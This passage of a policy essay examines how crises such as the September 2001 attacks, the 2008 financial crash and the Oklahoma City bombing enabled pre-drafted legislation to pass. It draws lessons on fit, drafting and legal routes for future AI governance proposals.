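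The **business records** provision addressed an old complaint with new text. FBI officials had long objected that they could get records in an intelligence case only by showing reasonable suspicion that the person was a foreign agent, which they found almost as hard as showing probable cause. The administration's draft would have covered any investigation seeking foreign intelligence. Congress narrowed this to investigations of terrorism and spying and barred investigations of Americans based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment.

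**The "significant purpose" test** seems to have been new. FISA orders are easier to get than criminal wiretaps in some respects, so the law allowed them only if a senior official certified that foreign intelligence was the purpose. This helped maintain "the wall" between intelligence officers and prosecutors. The administration asked to change "the purpose" to "a purpose". At the hearing on 25 September Feinstein suggested "a significant purpose", and the Justice Department then wrote a legal opinion defending her wording instead of the administration's. Senators had introduced a bill to change FISA in February 2000, after the troubled investigation of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. But it mostly concerned who had to approve a request, and one sponsor, Robert Torricelli, stressed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint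 Resolution* (2000) that it did not lower the standard of proof.

The newest provision, the "significant purpose" test, may also have mattered most. In *The System of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law*, Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton White House's chief counsellor for privacy, calls the fall of the wall a notable change. He also reports that FISA surveillance orders outnumbered ordinary criminal wiretap orders for the first time in 2003, by 1,724 to 1,442. The government's new focus on terrorism would have caused some of the growth in FISA orders under any law. Having a text ready is generally an advantage, but this test didn't need a finished bill because it changed only two words in an existing statute.

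The Justice Department also changed its position. In September 2000, it opposed a proposal from Kyl and Feinstein to let investigators share wiretap information with intelligence agencies. It argued that existing law already allowed sharing in important terrorism cases and that the proposal raised significant issues about information on Americans. A year later, under a new president, the department demanded a broader version and refused to let judges supervise the sharing.

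Some waiting proposals had nothing to do with surveillance. On 10 September, Leahy complained in the Senate that bills to help victims of crime had stalled. The attacks the next day left thousands of victims, so there was little need to argue that such bills were relevant. Six weeks later the Act contained substantial parts of his own bill, including the removal of a spending cap that had kept more than $700 million from victims and the services that support them.

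Ten years after the attacks, James Dempsey of CDT said they had "accelerated trends, and bent the curve" without creating anything new, though he added that this may be a minority view (Schwartz 2011, *How 9/11 changed privacy*). His view fits the history of tracing orders well. In 2000 the Justice Department and its critics both wanted to update the law on those orders and disagreed mainly about the role of judges, so Congress would probably have passed some version eventually. His view fits the "significant purpose" test much less well.

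The speed also caused problems for the Justice Department. A month after the signing, it asked Congress for at least five more changes to FISA, including roving wiretaps that named neither a person nor a place. CDT's *DOJ Proposes Further Surveillance Expansion* (2001) attributes the requests to hasty drafting, though the department may have wanted more than it had dared to ask for in September.

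### The call for encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Judd Gregg, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, wanted software makers to give investigators a way to obtain the keys under court supervision. He raised the idea in the Senate on 13 and 19 September 2001. In the second speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* (2001), he recalled hearing for four years that encryption was the FBI's biggest concern in monitoring terrorists. Because companies outside the United States also made encryption products, he proposed that a company selling encryption anywhere in the world would have to comply if it wanted to sell anything in the United States.

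The reaction was mostly hostile. Fisher (2001) reported in *Escrow* that security specialists feared the plan would weaken the country's defences and hamper online commerce and banking. On 4 October, the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote to Gregg, accusing him of trying to "roll back important reforms" and to impose unprecedented controls on technology (CCIA 2001). On 16 October, Gregg's spokesman said the senator had no intention of introducing a bill, which McCullagh (2001), in *Senator Backs Off Backdoors*, described as an abrupt change of mind. The change may have been less abrupt than it looked, because Cryptome, a website that had reposted Gregg's first speech from the Congressional Record, had noted on 19 September that his office had no present plans for legislation.

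Gregg's idea had an obvious link to the attacks and the FBI's long-standing support. The lack of a text was not the main obstacle, since a House committee had approved a bill in 1997 that required access to encrypted messages. But the tracing orders required phone and internet companies to do a little more of what they already did for investigators, while Gregg's plan would have made software companies around the world redesign their products, and there was no existing system of key access to amend. The industry had also recently won this argument, when the government relaxed its controls on exporting encryption in 2000, and its lobbyists were ready. Ashcroft was an unlikely ally because the 1998 bill he had sponsored with Leahy was meant largely to protect the use of encryption.

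The attacks did little to weaken the opponents' case and may have strengthened it. Software companies could argue on security grounds, because a government key to every bank's communications would be a target for the kind of enemy Gregg feared, while civil liberties groups that objected to tracing orders had to argue for privacy when most people were thinking about security.

### The lost privacy bills

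In September 1999 the Wall Street Journal and NBC asked Americans what concerned them most about the coming century. Loss of personal privacy came top, with 29% naming it first or second. No other issue, including terrorism, scored above 23%. In 2000 a majority of the commissioners at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, recommended an online privacy law. Many such bills were before Congress by 2001. Swire, who had worked on privacy in government, writes in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* that enactment "seemed a distinct possibility".

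After the attacks, members of Congress still introduced privacy bills and held hearings on them, but none came close to passing. One reason is that restrictions on companies' use of personal data now looked like an obstacle to catching terrorists. People spoke of the need to "connect the dots" by combining information about individuals, and companies that sold databases claimed that their products could have identified the hijackers if not for privacy laws. Swire adds that industry's voluntary privacy schemes also lost momentum, since companies had set them up partly to avoid legislation, which was no longer a threat.

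The attacks were not the only cause. eWeek's *Privacy May Suffer in Wake of Attacks* (2001) reported that Timothy Muris, the new FTC chairman, had opposed privacy legislation in early October, reversing the position of his predecessor, Robert Pitofsky. Muris favoured free markets and argued that it was too soon to know whether Congress could write a workable law. He might well have taken the same position without the attacks. The bills therefore lost their main official backer at about the time they lost the public's attention, and nobody can say which loss mattered more. One analyst thought Muris's speech would lead to more legislation, because businesses hate confusion more than they hate laws, but no such law followed.

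Privacy law still advanced in some states. A California law that took effect in 2003 required organisations to tell people when their sensitive data was stolen, and almost every other state later copied it. The law addressed a specific harm, and the legislature that passed it was not in charge of the war on terrorism. For the same reasons, supporters of an AI bill in Congress might be able to pursue a version in the states, unless Congress passes a national law that overrides (pre-empts) state laws on the subject.

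Preparing for a crisis therefore includes working out which crises would hurt a proposal. A terrorist attack would probably set back an AI rule that limits the collection of personal data, as it did the privacy bills. A disaster that made the public angry at careless companies could set back a proposal to exempt AI developers from safety testing, even if none of those companies made AI.

### Europe's passenger records

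Airlines keep a booking record for every passenger, including the itinerary, contact information and method of payment. After September 2001, the US government sought these records from European flights to spot suspects before they landed. Swire contrasts the resulting talks, which were about moving more data across the Atlantic, with earlier talks between the United States and the European Union that had limited such transfers.

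In February 2011, the European Commission proposed a directive under which EU countries would collect and analyse airline passenger records themselves. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee rejected it in April 2013 by 30 votes to 25, objecting to the collection of data on people not suspected of anything. National governments kept asking for it, and it returned to the agenda after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. In November 2015, attackers killed 130 people in Paris, and within three weeks negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on a text. Bombers then killed 32 people in Brussels on 22 March 2016. The Parliament passed the directive on 14 April by 461 votes to 179.

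The Brussels bombings came too late to shape the text, although they probably made it harder to vote against. The Paris attacks had more influence, but their link to the proposal was weak, because several of the attackers had crossed Europe by car and airline bookings don't record car journeys. Supporters only had to argue that police should know when suspected terrorists fly.

The Parliament also approved the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, on the same day in April 2016. Many members had wanted the two measures to advance together, and governments needed their votes to pass the directive. Supporters of privacy in Congress had no comparable leverage in 2001, because their bills were separate and the Senate passed the PATRIOT Act almost unanimously. Linking a vulnerable proposal to one that officials urgently want can protect it, if its supporters have enough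 votes to insist on the link.

### A test of fit

These cases suggest four conditions for judging whether a proposal fits a crisis:

- Supporters can state the link in one sentence.
- An official in office already wants the power or the change.
- There is an existing law to amend.
- No strong opponent keeps both the will and the means to block the proposal after the crisis.

Three other failed proposals help to check the conditions. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman tried to widen emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases. Republicans, including Ashcroft, voted down his amendment. In 2001, the Justice Department wanted to change the McDade law, which makes federal prosecutors follow state ethics rules. The Senate's bill included the change, but House negotiators insisted on removing it and the administration gave in. Leahy also wanted a wider federal hate crimes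 law after a wave of attacks on Arab Americans and Muslims, but the administration asked Congress to postpone that debate.

| Proposal | One-sentence link | Official wants it | Law to amend | Free of strong opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four surveillance powers, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| Stricter court check on tracing orders, 2001 | No | No | Yes | No | Dropped |
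| Change to the McDade law, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Wider hate crimes law, 2001 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Postponed |
| Access to encryption keys, 2001 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Never introduced |
| Internet privacy bills, 2001 | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
| Emergency wiretaps, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Defeated |
| Passenger records, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Passed |

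The answers are judgements, and others could fairly dispute a few. The column on opponents matches the results perfectly, which should make a reader suspicious, because it is easy to call an opponent strong after a proposal has failed. Anyone applying the condition in advance has to ask what the opponent would say in public the day after the crisis, and whether that would sound better or worse than before. They should also ask whether the opponent controls a necessary step, as the House negotiators did with the McDade law. In the encryption case, the answers to both questions would have been a clear warning by the end of September.

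Having an existing law to amend seems to be the least important of the four. The passenger records directive was a new law, but officials had been negotiating a complete draft since 2011, which apparently made up for the lack of a statute. The "significant purpose" test had no finished text, but amending an existing statute made up for that.

Support from an official matters more and is harder to predict, because it depends on who is in office when the crisis comes. Ashcroft voted against wider wiretaps as a senator in 1995 and demanded them as Attorney General in 2001. The Justice Department opposed Kyl and Feinstein in 2000 and supported them a year later. A proposal that appeals to only one party's officials may lack support if a crisis comes while the other party is in office. Officials also have to agree with each other. In 2001, while the anthrax letters were in the news, the administration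 proposed new regulations on dangerous biological agents and then withdrew them, apparently because its agencies could not agree.

A proposal nearly always needs a one-sentence link to the crisis, but the link doesn't have to be accurate. Leahy objected to claims that the new powers could have prevented the September attacks, and called any guarantee against future attacks a false promise. He still supported roving wiretaps, on the narrower ground that suspects can easily change phones. That kind of link holds up much better under later scrutiny because it depends on a weakness in the law, not on a claim about how one attack could have been stopped.

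A more basic limitation is that the test is based on a handful of cases, all about terrorism and all but one American, and leaves out proposals that were ready but that nobody noticed. Most of the successful proposals gave more power to the police and intelligence agencies already in charge of responding. Many AI proposals would instead restrict companies or create a new regulator, which would have no officials yet to argue for it. A defence ministry that wanted its own AI systems exempted from testing rules could make its case from the first day of a crisis, but supporters of a licence for frontier AI would need to find an existing agency that wants to run it.

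## Writing the text in advance: financial data law after the 2008 crash

A proposal that fits a crisis still has to be written into law. When time is short, a few committee staff and agency lawyers do the drafting, and they would usually rather edit a draft than start one. A text prepared in advance already specifies the definitions, legal powers, responsible agency and source of money.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crash. The act is a useful test of how much drafting text in advance helps, because supporters had prepared its parts to very different degrees. A group of academics and officials had a complete bill for an office to collect financial data. The new consumer protection bureau began as a journal article with no legal text. The provision giving consumers a right to their own financial data was about a page long and left most of the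 detail to the new bureau.

### How a workshop paper became a federal office

In September 2008, US officials had to decide whether to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers without knowing which other firms would fail with it. They let it go bankrupt. The next day a $64.8 billion money market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw from other funds. In the same few days the Treasury Secretary learned how much trouble the insurer AIG was in because it had insured $441 billion of mortgage securities against losses. Mendelowitz and Liechty (2010), in *The National Institute of Finance*, told a Senate subcommittee that officials had been "flying blind."

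John Liechty taught marketing and statistics at Penn State. In February 2009, five months after Lehman failed, he went to a workshop on financial risk and asked who had data on the whole financial system. Liechty (2011), in *Oversight of the Office of Financial Research & Financial Stability Oversight Council*, recalls being told that nobody did, and that nobody could collect it without new legal authority and more money. On the second day, the participants split into groups to write academic papers on possible research. As DuBois recounts in a Penn State article, Liechty and two colleagues, Mark Flood and Mark Reesor, instead wrote a policy paper calling for a National Institute of Finance.

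They soon recruited Allan Mendelowitz, a former director of the Federal Housing Finance Board, whose contacts got them meetings with the main bank regulators. Their weekly conference call grew from five people to more than 40, and their committee eventually had over 130 members, though only 60 could let it publish their names. The committee never raised any money. In June 2009 they sent somebody to pitch the idea to a Washington think tank. Carrier Management (2013) describes their proposal as a National Weather Service for financial storms, which was an excellent way to link it to the crash in one sentence.

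Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, introduced their proposal as a bill, S. 3005, on 4 February 2010. The group then worked with his staff to get it into the much larger reform bill that Christopher Dodd was steering through the Senate Banking Committee. They won over Bob Corker, a Republican senator, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, in a meeting that was scheduled for 20 minutes and lasted 65.

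Opposition was light. Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the committee, complained of "unprecedented authority" over data, as A-Team Insight's *US Republican Senator Shelby Attacks Idea of Office of Financial Research* reported. Karl Rove, a former adviser to President Bush, warned of Big Brother. The banks might have fought it, but they were busy with other parts of the reform. Those that noticed it had a reason to like it because Morgan Stanley estimated that common data standards would cut operating costs by 20% to 30%.

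The more important opponent was Timothy Geithner, by then Treasury Secretary, who strongly opposed the office, according to Better Markets' *The Disappointing Office of Financial Research* (2014). Congress still created the office and put it in the Treasury.

The group did none of this preparation before the crash. It had not yet thought of an institute when Lehman failed, and it had no bill for another 17 months. It succeeded because Congress took 22 months to pass its main response. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in six weeks, so a group that began drafting then would have missed the vote. Nobody can know in advance how quickly Congress will act, so it is safer to prepare for a fast response.

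### What the bill settled

The Congressional Record (2010) prints Reed's bill in full. The bill opens with 35 findings, which create no duties but gave senators their arguments. One is that a financial firm had already built a system that could calculate its exposure to many trading partners within an hour, so the idea was feasible. According to another, the industry had failed to agree on common data standards, despite years of trying, because each firm would benefit only if enough others adopted the same standard. Each firm therefore waited for the others, and only a legal requirement could end the delay.

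The bill defined a "financial entity" as any organisation or person whose financial activity might contribute to systemic risk. It listed banks, insurers, hedge funds, mortgage brokers and many others, and let the institute's director add new types by rule. This mattered because firms can move risky business to whichever kind of company the law has missed. In an interview with DerivSource, Arthur Small, an economist in the group, used the same argument against insurers who wanted an exemption, citing the insurer AIG.

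The institute could demand data from American firms about their business anywhere in the world, and from foreign firms about their business in the United States. It could fine those that refused. Staff who had seen confidential data could not work for a financial firm for a year afterwards.

An agency's opponents often need only to delay, and the cleverest clauses would have made delay much less useful by setting out what would happen if nobody acted. The heads of the financial regulators would sit on the institute's board, and some of them might resent a new rival. They could reject its budget only by a two-thirds vote, and if they didn't vote within 60 days, the budget took effect. If they failed to agree on how to divide the cost among firms, the director would decide. During its first four years the institute could borrow against its future income, so it could start hiring before it had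 collected any fees.

The bill also had gaps. It set no date for the first databases, left the size of fines to the institute, and included little on how its requirements would fit with the reports firms already sent to regulators. The director's 15-year term, with a pension equal to the final year's salary, was probably never going to become law. The table compares Reed's bill with the law.

| Subject | Reed's bill, February 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 |
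|---|---|---|
| Status | Independent agency | Office inside the Treasury |
| Director's term | 15 years | 6 years |
| Budget | Takes effect unless two-thirds of the regulators on the board reject it | Director sets it in consultation with the Treasury Secretary |
| Source of money | Fees from every firm that reports data | Federal Reserve for two years, then fees from the largest firms |
| Overlap with other regulators | Almost nothing | Office must use their existing data where possible |
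| Public databases | Financial entities and instruments | Financial companies and instruments |

The group kept its functions but lost most of its independence. Some of the wording on functions also survived. Reed's bill required databases "in a manner that is easily accessible to the public," and the same phrase appears in the Senate reform bill that A-Team Insight quoted. Small was optimistic that the director, though subordinate to the Treasury Secretary on paper, would be effectively independent in practice.

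### A weak office and a successful code

The Office of Financial Research did not get a confirmed director until 2013, and by the end of that year Carrier Management described it as struggling to stay relevant. *Resurrecting the Office of Financial Research*, a law article, blames its decline on an unsupportive Treasury and resistance from other regulators, followed by deep cuts under the first Trump administration. The office did eventually fill some of the data gaps from 2008. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* calls its data on repo, a huge market in very short-term loans, a significant achievement, but the office began collecting those data only in 2019.

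Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to abolish the Office of Financial Research. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that its staff fell from 205 in January 2025 to 109 that September, and that the Treasury then sent layoff notices that would leave 72. An attempt to close the office through the 2025 budget law failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, disallowed the provision. The office has had no confirmed director since 2022.

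The bill's original protections might have helped. An office outside the Treasury, with a budget that took effect unless its rivals voted it down, would have been harder to underfund. But a determined Congress and president can dismantle an independent agency too.

Reed's bill required a unique identifier for every financial entity, and this part of the plan did much better. Before the crash, financial firms and regulators used different codes and names for the same companies, and a large bank could consist of hundreds of legally separate companies with similar names. Anyone adding up what a firm owed to Lehman first had to work out which Lehman company each contract was with. In November 2010, the Treasury called for a common code, and the next year the G20 group of large economies backed a worldwide version. This became the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for any company or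 other organisation that is a party to a financial contract. A foundation in Switzerland has run the system since 2014. Since 2018, European Union rules have barred investment firms from trading for a company that lacks a code.

The companion database of financial instruments made far less progress. In *The OFR's Other Tougher Job*, Mendelowitz praised the work on company codes and urged the office to start defining the instrument data. A company needs only one code, but a description of a derivative has to cover everything the parties owe each other and when.

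Once the identifier existed, regulators in many countries could write it into their own rules, so it no longer depended on one office's budget. People drafting AI proposals could likewise separate out a piece such as a standard form for accident reports or a standard code for each AI model. Other agencies could then adopt it even if the new regulator never opened, or opened and then shrank.

### Warren's article

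Elizabeth Warren, then a professor at Harvard Law School, published *Unsafe at Any Rate* in the journal Democracy in the summer of 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed. She pointed out that Americans could take out a mortgage that gave them a one-in-five chance of losing their home, though they could not buy a toaster with the same chance of bursting into flames. A federal commission checked toaster safety, so she proposed a similar one for loans and credit cards.

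Her article was clearly linked to the coming crash and modeled its proposed agency on a familiar one, but it contained no legal text. After the crash, the Obama administration adopted the idea, and in June 2009 the Treasury sent Congress a detailed bill. The Senate Banking Committee justified the proposal partly on the grounds that the Federal Reserve, which wrote most of the consumer rules, had repeatedly failed to act when Congress demanded it. In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Federal Reserve funds without an annual vote in Congress.

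The banks fought this bureau much harder than they fought the Office of Financial Research, and the idea still succeeded. An outsider can therefore do without a ready text if the government adopts the idea and has time to write one, as happened with Warren's proposal. If the window had lasted only six weeks, officials would have had to draft the law while they dealt with the emergency, and they would more likely have extended the powers of an existing agency than created a new one.

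The bureau's funding has become a target, as the data office's did. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. In September 2026 House Republicans introduced a bill to change the bureau's funding and its powers to write and enforce rules, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026).

### Section 1033: a right without the details

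Section 1033 of Dodd-Frank requires a bank to give customers, on request, the information it holds about their accounts in a usable electronic form. The crash involved bad loans and had almost nothing to do with customers' access to their data. The section, a small part of a law of about 2,300 pages, is the Act's clearest example of a crisis helping to pass a largely unrelated change to data rules.

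Congress made the right subject to rules that the bureau would write, but set no deadline for them. It also left the most important questions open. Another section of the Act defines a consumer to include a "representative" acting for that person, but it doesn't settle whether a budgeting app counts as one. Congress also didn't decide whether a bank could charge the app for the data, or who would pay if thieves stole it.

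The bureau asked for comments in 2016, published non-binding principles in 2017 and proposed a rule in 2023. Meanwhile many apps got the data by asking customers for their bank passwords and logging in as them. The final rule came in October 2024, 14 years after the Act. It let authorised apps collect the data, barred banks from charging for access and gave the largest banks until April 2026 to comply.

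Banking groups sued on the day the bureau announced the rule. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau told the court that its own rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. That October a federal judge barred the bureau from enforcing the rule in the meantime. By 5 August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). The bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts predicted that either the banks or the financial technology companies would sue, depending on the fee terms (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

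So 16 years after Congress created the right, the bureau still had no rule it could enforce against banks. Section 1033 also required the bureau to promote standard formats for the data, but the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* still lists a lack of standardisation among the main obstacles.

Congress treated mortgages differently in the same Act. It gave the bureau until January 2013 to write rules requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay. If the bureau missed the date, the statute's requirements would take effect anyway, without the exceptions and explanations that lenders wanted. American drafters call this a hammer, because it gives the industry a reason to want the rules finished. The bureau issued its main mortgage rule 11 days before the deadline. Mortgages would have come first anyway because they were far closer to the cause of the crash, but this doesn't explain a gap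 of nearly 12 years.

A better draft of section 1033 would have left the file formats to the bureau and settled in the statute who could collect the data, whether banks could charge for it and when the right took effect. There are reasonable arguments for the short clause. Rules written for the technology of 2010 might have aged badly, but the dispute over fees was about money and would have looked much the same in 2010 as in 2026. Vague wording also often helps a provision pass, and if Congress had tried to ban fees in 2010, the banks might have noticed section 1033 and killed it. With a more detailed draft, supporters could still have traded away one of these terms in negotiation, but they would have known what they were giving up.

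### The three-page bank rescue

On 20 September 2008, five days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill to let it buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how AI safety advocates could prepare for a crisis, gabsherm writes that the Treasury had drafted the bill months earlier. This seems to confuse the bill with "Break the Glass", a memo that Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote in April 2008, with options for buying assets from banks or investing in them directly. The policy was ready in advance, but the Treasury wrote the legal text in a few days.

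The Treasury's original text was poor. It asked for all the money at once, offered Congress only occasional reports and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Members of both parties objected, and a week of negotiation produced a bill about 35 times as long.

| | Treasury draft, 20 September | House bill, 29 September | Law, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in pages | 3 | About 110 | About 450 |
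| The $700 billion | Available at once | In instalments | In instalments |
| Oversight | Reports to Congress | An inspector general and two oversight bodies | Same |
| Courts | No review | Limited review | Limited review |
| Executives' pay | No limits | Some limits | Some limits |
| Unrelated additions | None | Few | Tax breaks, mental health insurance rules |
| Vote in the House | None | Failed, 205 to 228 | Passed, 263 to 171 |

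The House rejected the negotiated bill even though the president and the leaders of both parties supported it. The election was five weeks away, and members' offices were getting large numbers of calls opposing the rescue. Many Republicans disliked the government buying private assets, and many Democrats thought the bill did too much for banks and too little for people losing their homes. Better drafting could not have answered most of these objections.

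American stock indexes fell by about 7% to 9% that day. The Senate then added many popular tax breaks and a higher limit on federal deposit insurance, up from $100,000 to $250,000 per account. It attached the whole package to a House bill on equal insurance cover for mental illness, which became law as part of the rescue. The bill's supporters had campaigned for years. Their text was ready when the Senate needed a bill to carry the rescue, and they did not have to argue that it would help the banks.

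The additions won votes, but the fall in the market probably changed more minds. Without a record of members' private reasons, nobody can tell how many votes each one changed. A supporter of a small, finished proposal could have benefited either way.

The rescue law's definition of "troubled assets" covered mortgages and any other financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought it necessary to buy for financial stability. Eleven days after the president signed the law, the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on shares in banks, which was not the plan it had presented to Congress. The broad definition let the government change course without a second vote. It also let officials do something that members of Congress hadn't knowingly approved, so anyone writing emergency powers over AI should expect opponents to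 raise this example.

### Draft bills from the Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to recommend a national strategy against cyberattacks. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher chaired it, and other serving legislators and officials sat on it. In March 2020 it published more than 80 recommendations. It then released legislative language for about 50 of them, so a committee that liked an idea could copy the text. By January 2021 around 25 had become law through the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

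One recommendation was a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks. In December 2020, nine months after the report, Americans learned that hackers had broken into government agencies by hiding code in updates to network software from the company SolarWinds. The security company that discovered the attack told the government voluntarily, as it had no general duty to do so. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline followed in May 2021, but an attempt to add a reporting requirement to that year's defence bill still failed. Congress did not pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act until March 2022, as part of a bill to fund the government. Russia had invaded Ukraine shortly before, which made officials worry about attacks on American infrastructure.

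The companies the law covers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But Congress left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide which companies and incidents counted. The agency published a proposal in 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The deadline alone was evidently not enough, and unlike the mortgage provisions, this law had no fallback that would take effect if the agency was late.

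gabsherm credits the commission with getting roughly 80% of its recommendations implemented over five years. That figure is generous, since the commission's successor project reached it by including recommendations that were only nearing implementation. The commission's record is still much better than that of most expert reports. Its draft bills probably helped, but so did having legislators as members, who could introduce the bills themselves. gabsherm notes that the laws in all of his examples came from relationships inside government. Liechty's committee is a partial exception, because it started outside, but it needed a former official to open the doors.

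A technical standard can also be drafted in advance. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began a public competition for encryption that quantum computers could not break, and it published the first three finished standards in August 2024. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the weaknesses do not affect the new standards. Because a replacement already existed, the response was mainly to switch sooner, and both companies moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery, and that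 on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch.

### Chatham House on off-the-shelf agreements

International agreements are harder to prepare than national laws because no single legislature can adopt them. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argue that governments should draft "off-the-shelf" AI agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes cooperation possible. They set three conditions for such a draft:

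- Governments have already agreed its core, including its scope, the main duties, the technical and political language, and in general terms how to handle compliance.
- They can adapt it easily, by choosing the modules that suit the crisis and by amending it later.
- Existing bodies are ready to monitor and enforce it, alone or alongside new ones.

Much of this matches the American cases. The legal entity identifier spread through existing regulators, while the Office of Financial Research, which Congress had to create, struggled. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly argue that the G20 and central banks gained power quickly after the crash because they already existed.

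Their account of the crash is too simple in one respect. They list "clear causation" among the reasons the response succeeded, and say that the way losses spread was well understood. Mendelowitz and Liechty based their campaign on the opposite claim, that officials had no idea how losses would spread from Lehman or AIG. Perhaps governments agreed on the general diagnosis, which was enough for cooperation, but lacked the details they needed to decide what to do about a particular firm.

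The paper's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Some governments had been submitting draft amendments since 2009, so negotiators had a text and an enforcement system when political support arrived. It is a good example of preparing a draft early and relying mainly on an existing treaty. It is a weaker example of a crisis, because the agreement came from years of diplomacy, including a deal between the United States and China, rather than from a sudden disaster.

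Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that governments can draft an agreement now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and how to share the costs, until they approve it. This may be the only way to get rival governments to draft anything. But section 1033 shows what can happen to questions that drafters postpone. In a crisis, governments would have to settle them in a few days or, more likely, adopt the agreement without settling them. A sensible compromise would be to write two or three complete versions of each disputed clause in advance, so that ministers only have to choose one.

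### A drafting checklist

gabsherm advises advocates to keep their proposals short enough to start a negotiation and precise enough to survive scrutiny. These aims conflict, as the three-page rescue bill demonstrated, so it's better to have two documents. A one-page summary is for ministers, legislators and journalists, and a full text is for the lawyers. Supporters should also decide privately which clauses they would give up. Liechty's committee kept its databases and lost the clauses that would have protected the office, and a smaller institute with a safer budget might have been the better bargain.

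The table lists what the full text should settle. Its last column applies each item to a hypothetical rule requiring frontier AI developers to report serious accidents. A proposal to loosen the rules needs to settle the same items. For example, an exemption for AI systems used in disaster relief has to specify which systems qualify, which rules do not apply to them, who decides and when the exemption ends.

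| Item | What to settle in advance | Example: AI accident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Who and what the rule covers, and who can update the list | Which developers must report, what counts as a serious accident, and a yearly review of both |
| Powers | What the agency may order, and what it may not | It may demand records about an accident but may not order a model off the market |
| Agency | A named body, preferably an existing one that wants the job, and who can overrule its head | The office that already receives reports of cyberattacks |
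| Money | The source for the first year and for later years, and what happens if nobody approves a budget | A transfer from existing funds, then a fee on the developers, with last year's budget continuing by default |
| Access to data | What firms must hand over, in what format, who else may see it and how the agency protects it | One standard form, which named regulators may share, and a public summary without trade secrets |
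| Enforcement | The size of the penalty, who imposes it and where to appeal | A fine for each day of delay, with an appeal to a court |
| Dates | When the duty begins, when the agency must finish its rules, what applies if it is late, and when the law ends or needs renewal | A basic duty to report within 72 hours takes effect after 180 days, with or without detailed rules |
| Relation to other laws | Which national and state rules it replaces, and which it leaves alone | One report satisfies every national agency, and a clause settles whether state reporting laws still apply |

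## Choosing the legal route and the time limit: biotechnology rules after bombings, pandemics and drought

Supporters of a finished text can attach it to a larger bill, pass it as a separate law, or persuade ministers to use powers they already have. If they only want to relax an existing rule, they can ask for a derogation, which is a formal, limited exemption. Over the past 30 years, crises have changed biotechnology rules by all four routes, so we can roughly compare how fast each one works, how long the result lasts and how easily it can be undone.

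Drafters also have to decide whether the rule should expire. Legislators often accept a power they dislike if it comes with a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless they renew it. Surveillance law has the fullest record of such clauses, because Congress set 16 sections of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005.

### Plague bacteria in an antiterrorism law

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb made of fertiliser and fuel killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City. Congress responded a year later with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. Although the bombing did not involve pathogens, one section of the act required the health department to list dangerous ones and control their transfer between laboratories.

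The section on pathogens was a response to a much smaller event. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud. Two months before the purchase, a sect had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, which made it easy to argue that terrorists might use germs next. Harris's purchase probably would not have led to a law by itself, but a terrorism bill was already moving, and lawmakers could add a short section on pathogens to it.

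The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in April 1997, two years after the bombing. Laboratories that shipped or received the listed pathogens had to register, which closed the gap that Harris had used. This left a larger gap open, because laboratories that already held the pathogens and never sent any out did not have to register.

### A separate law after the anthrax letters

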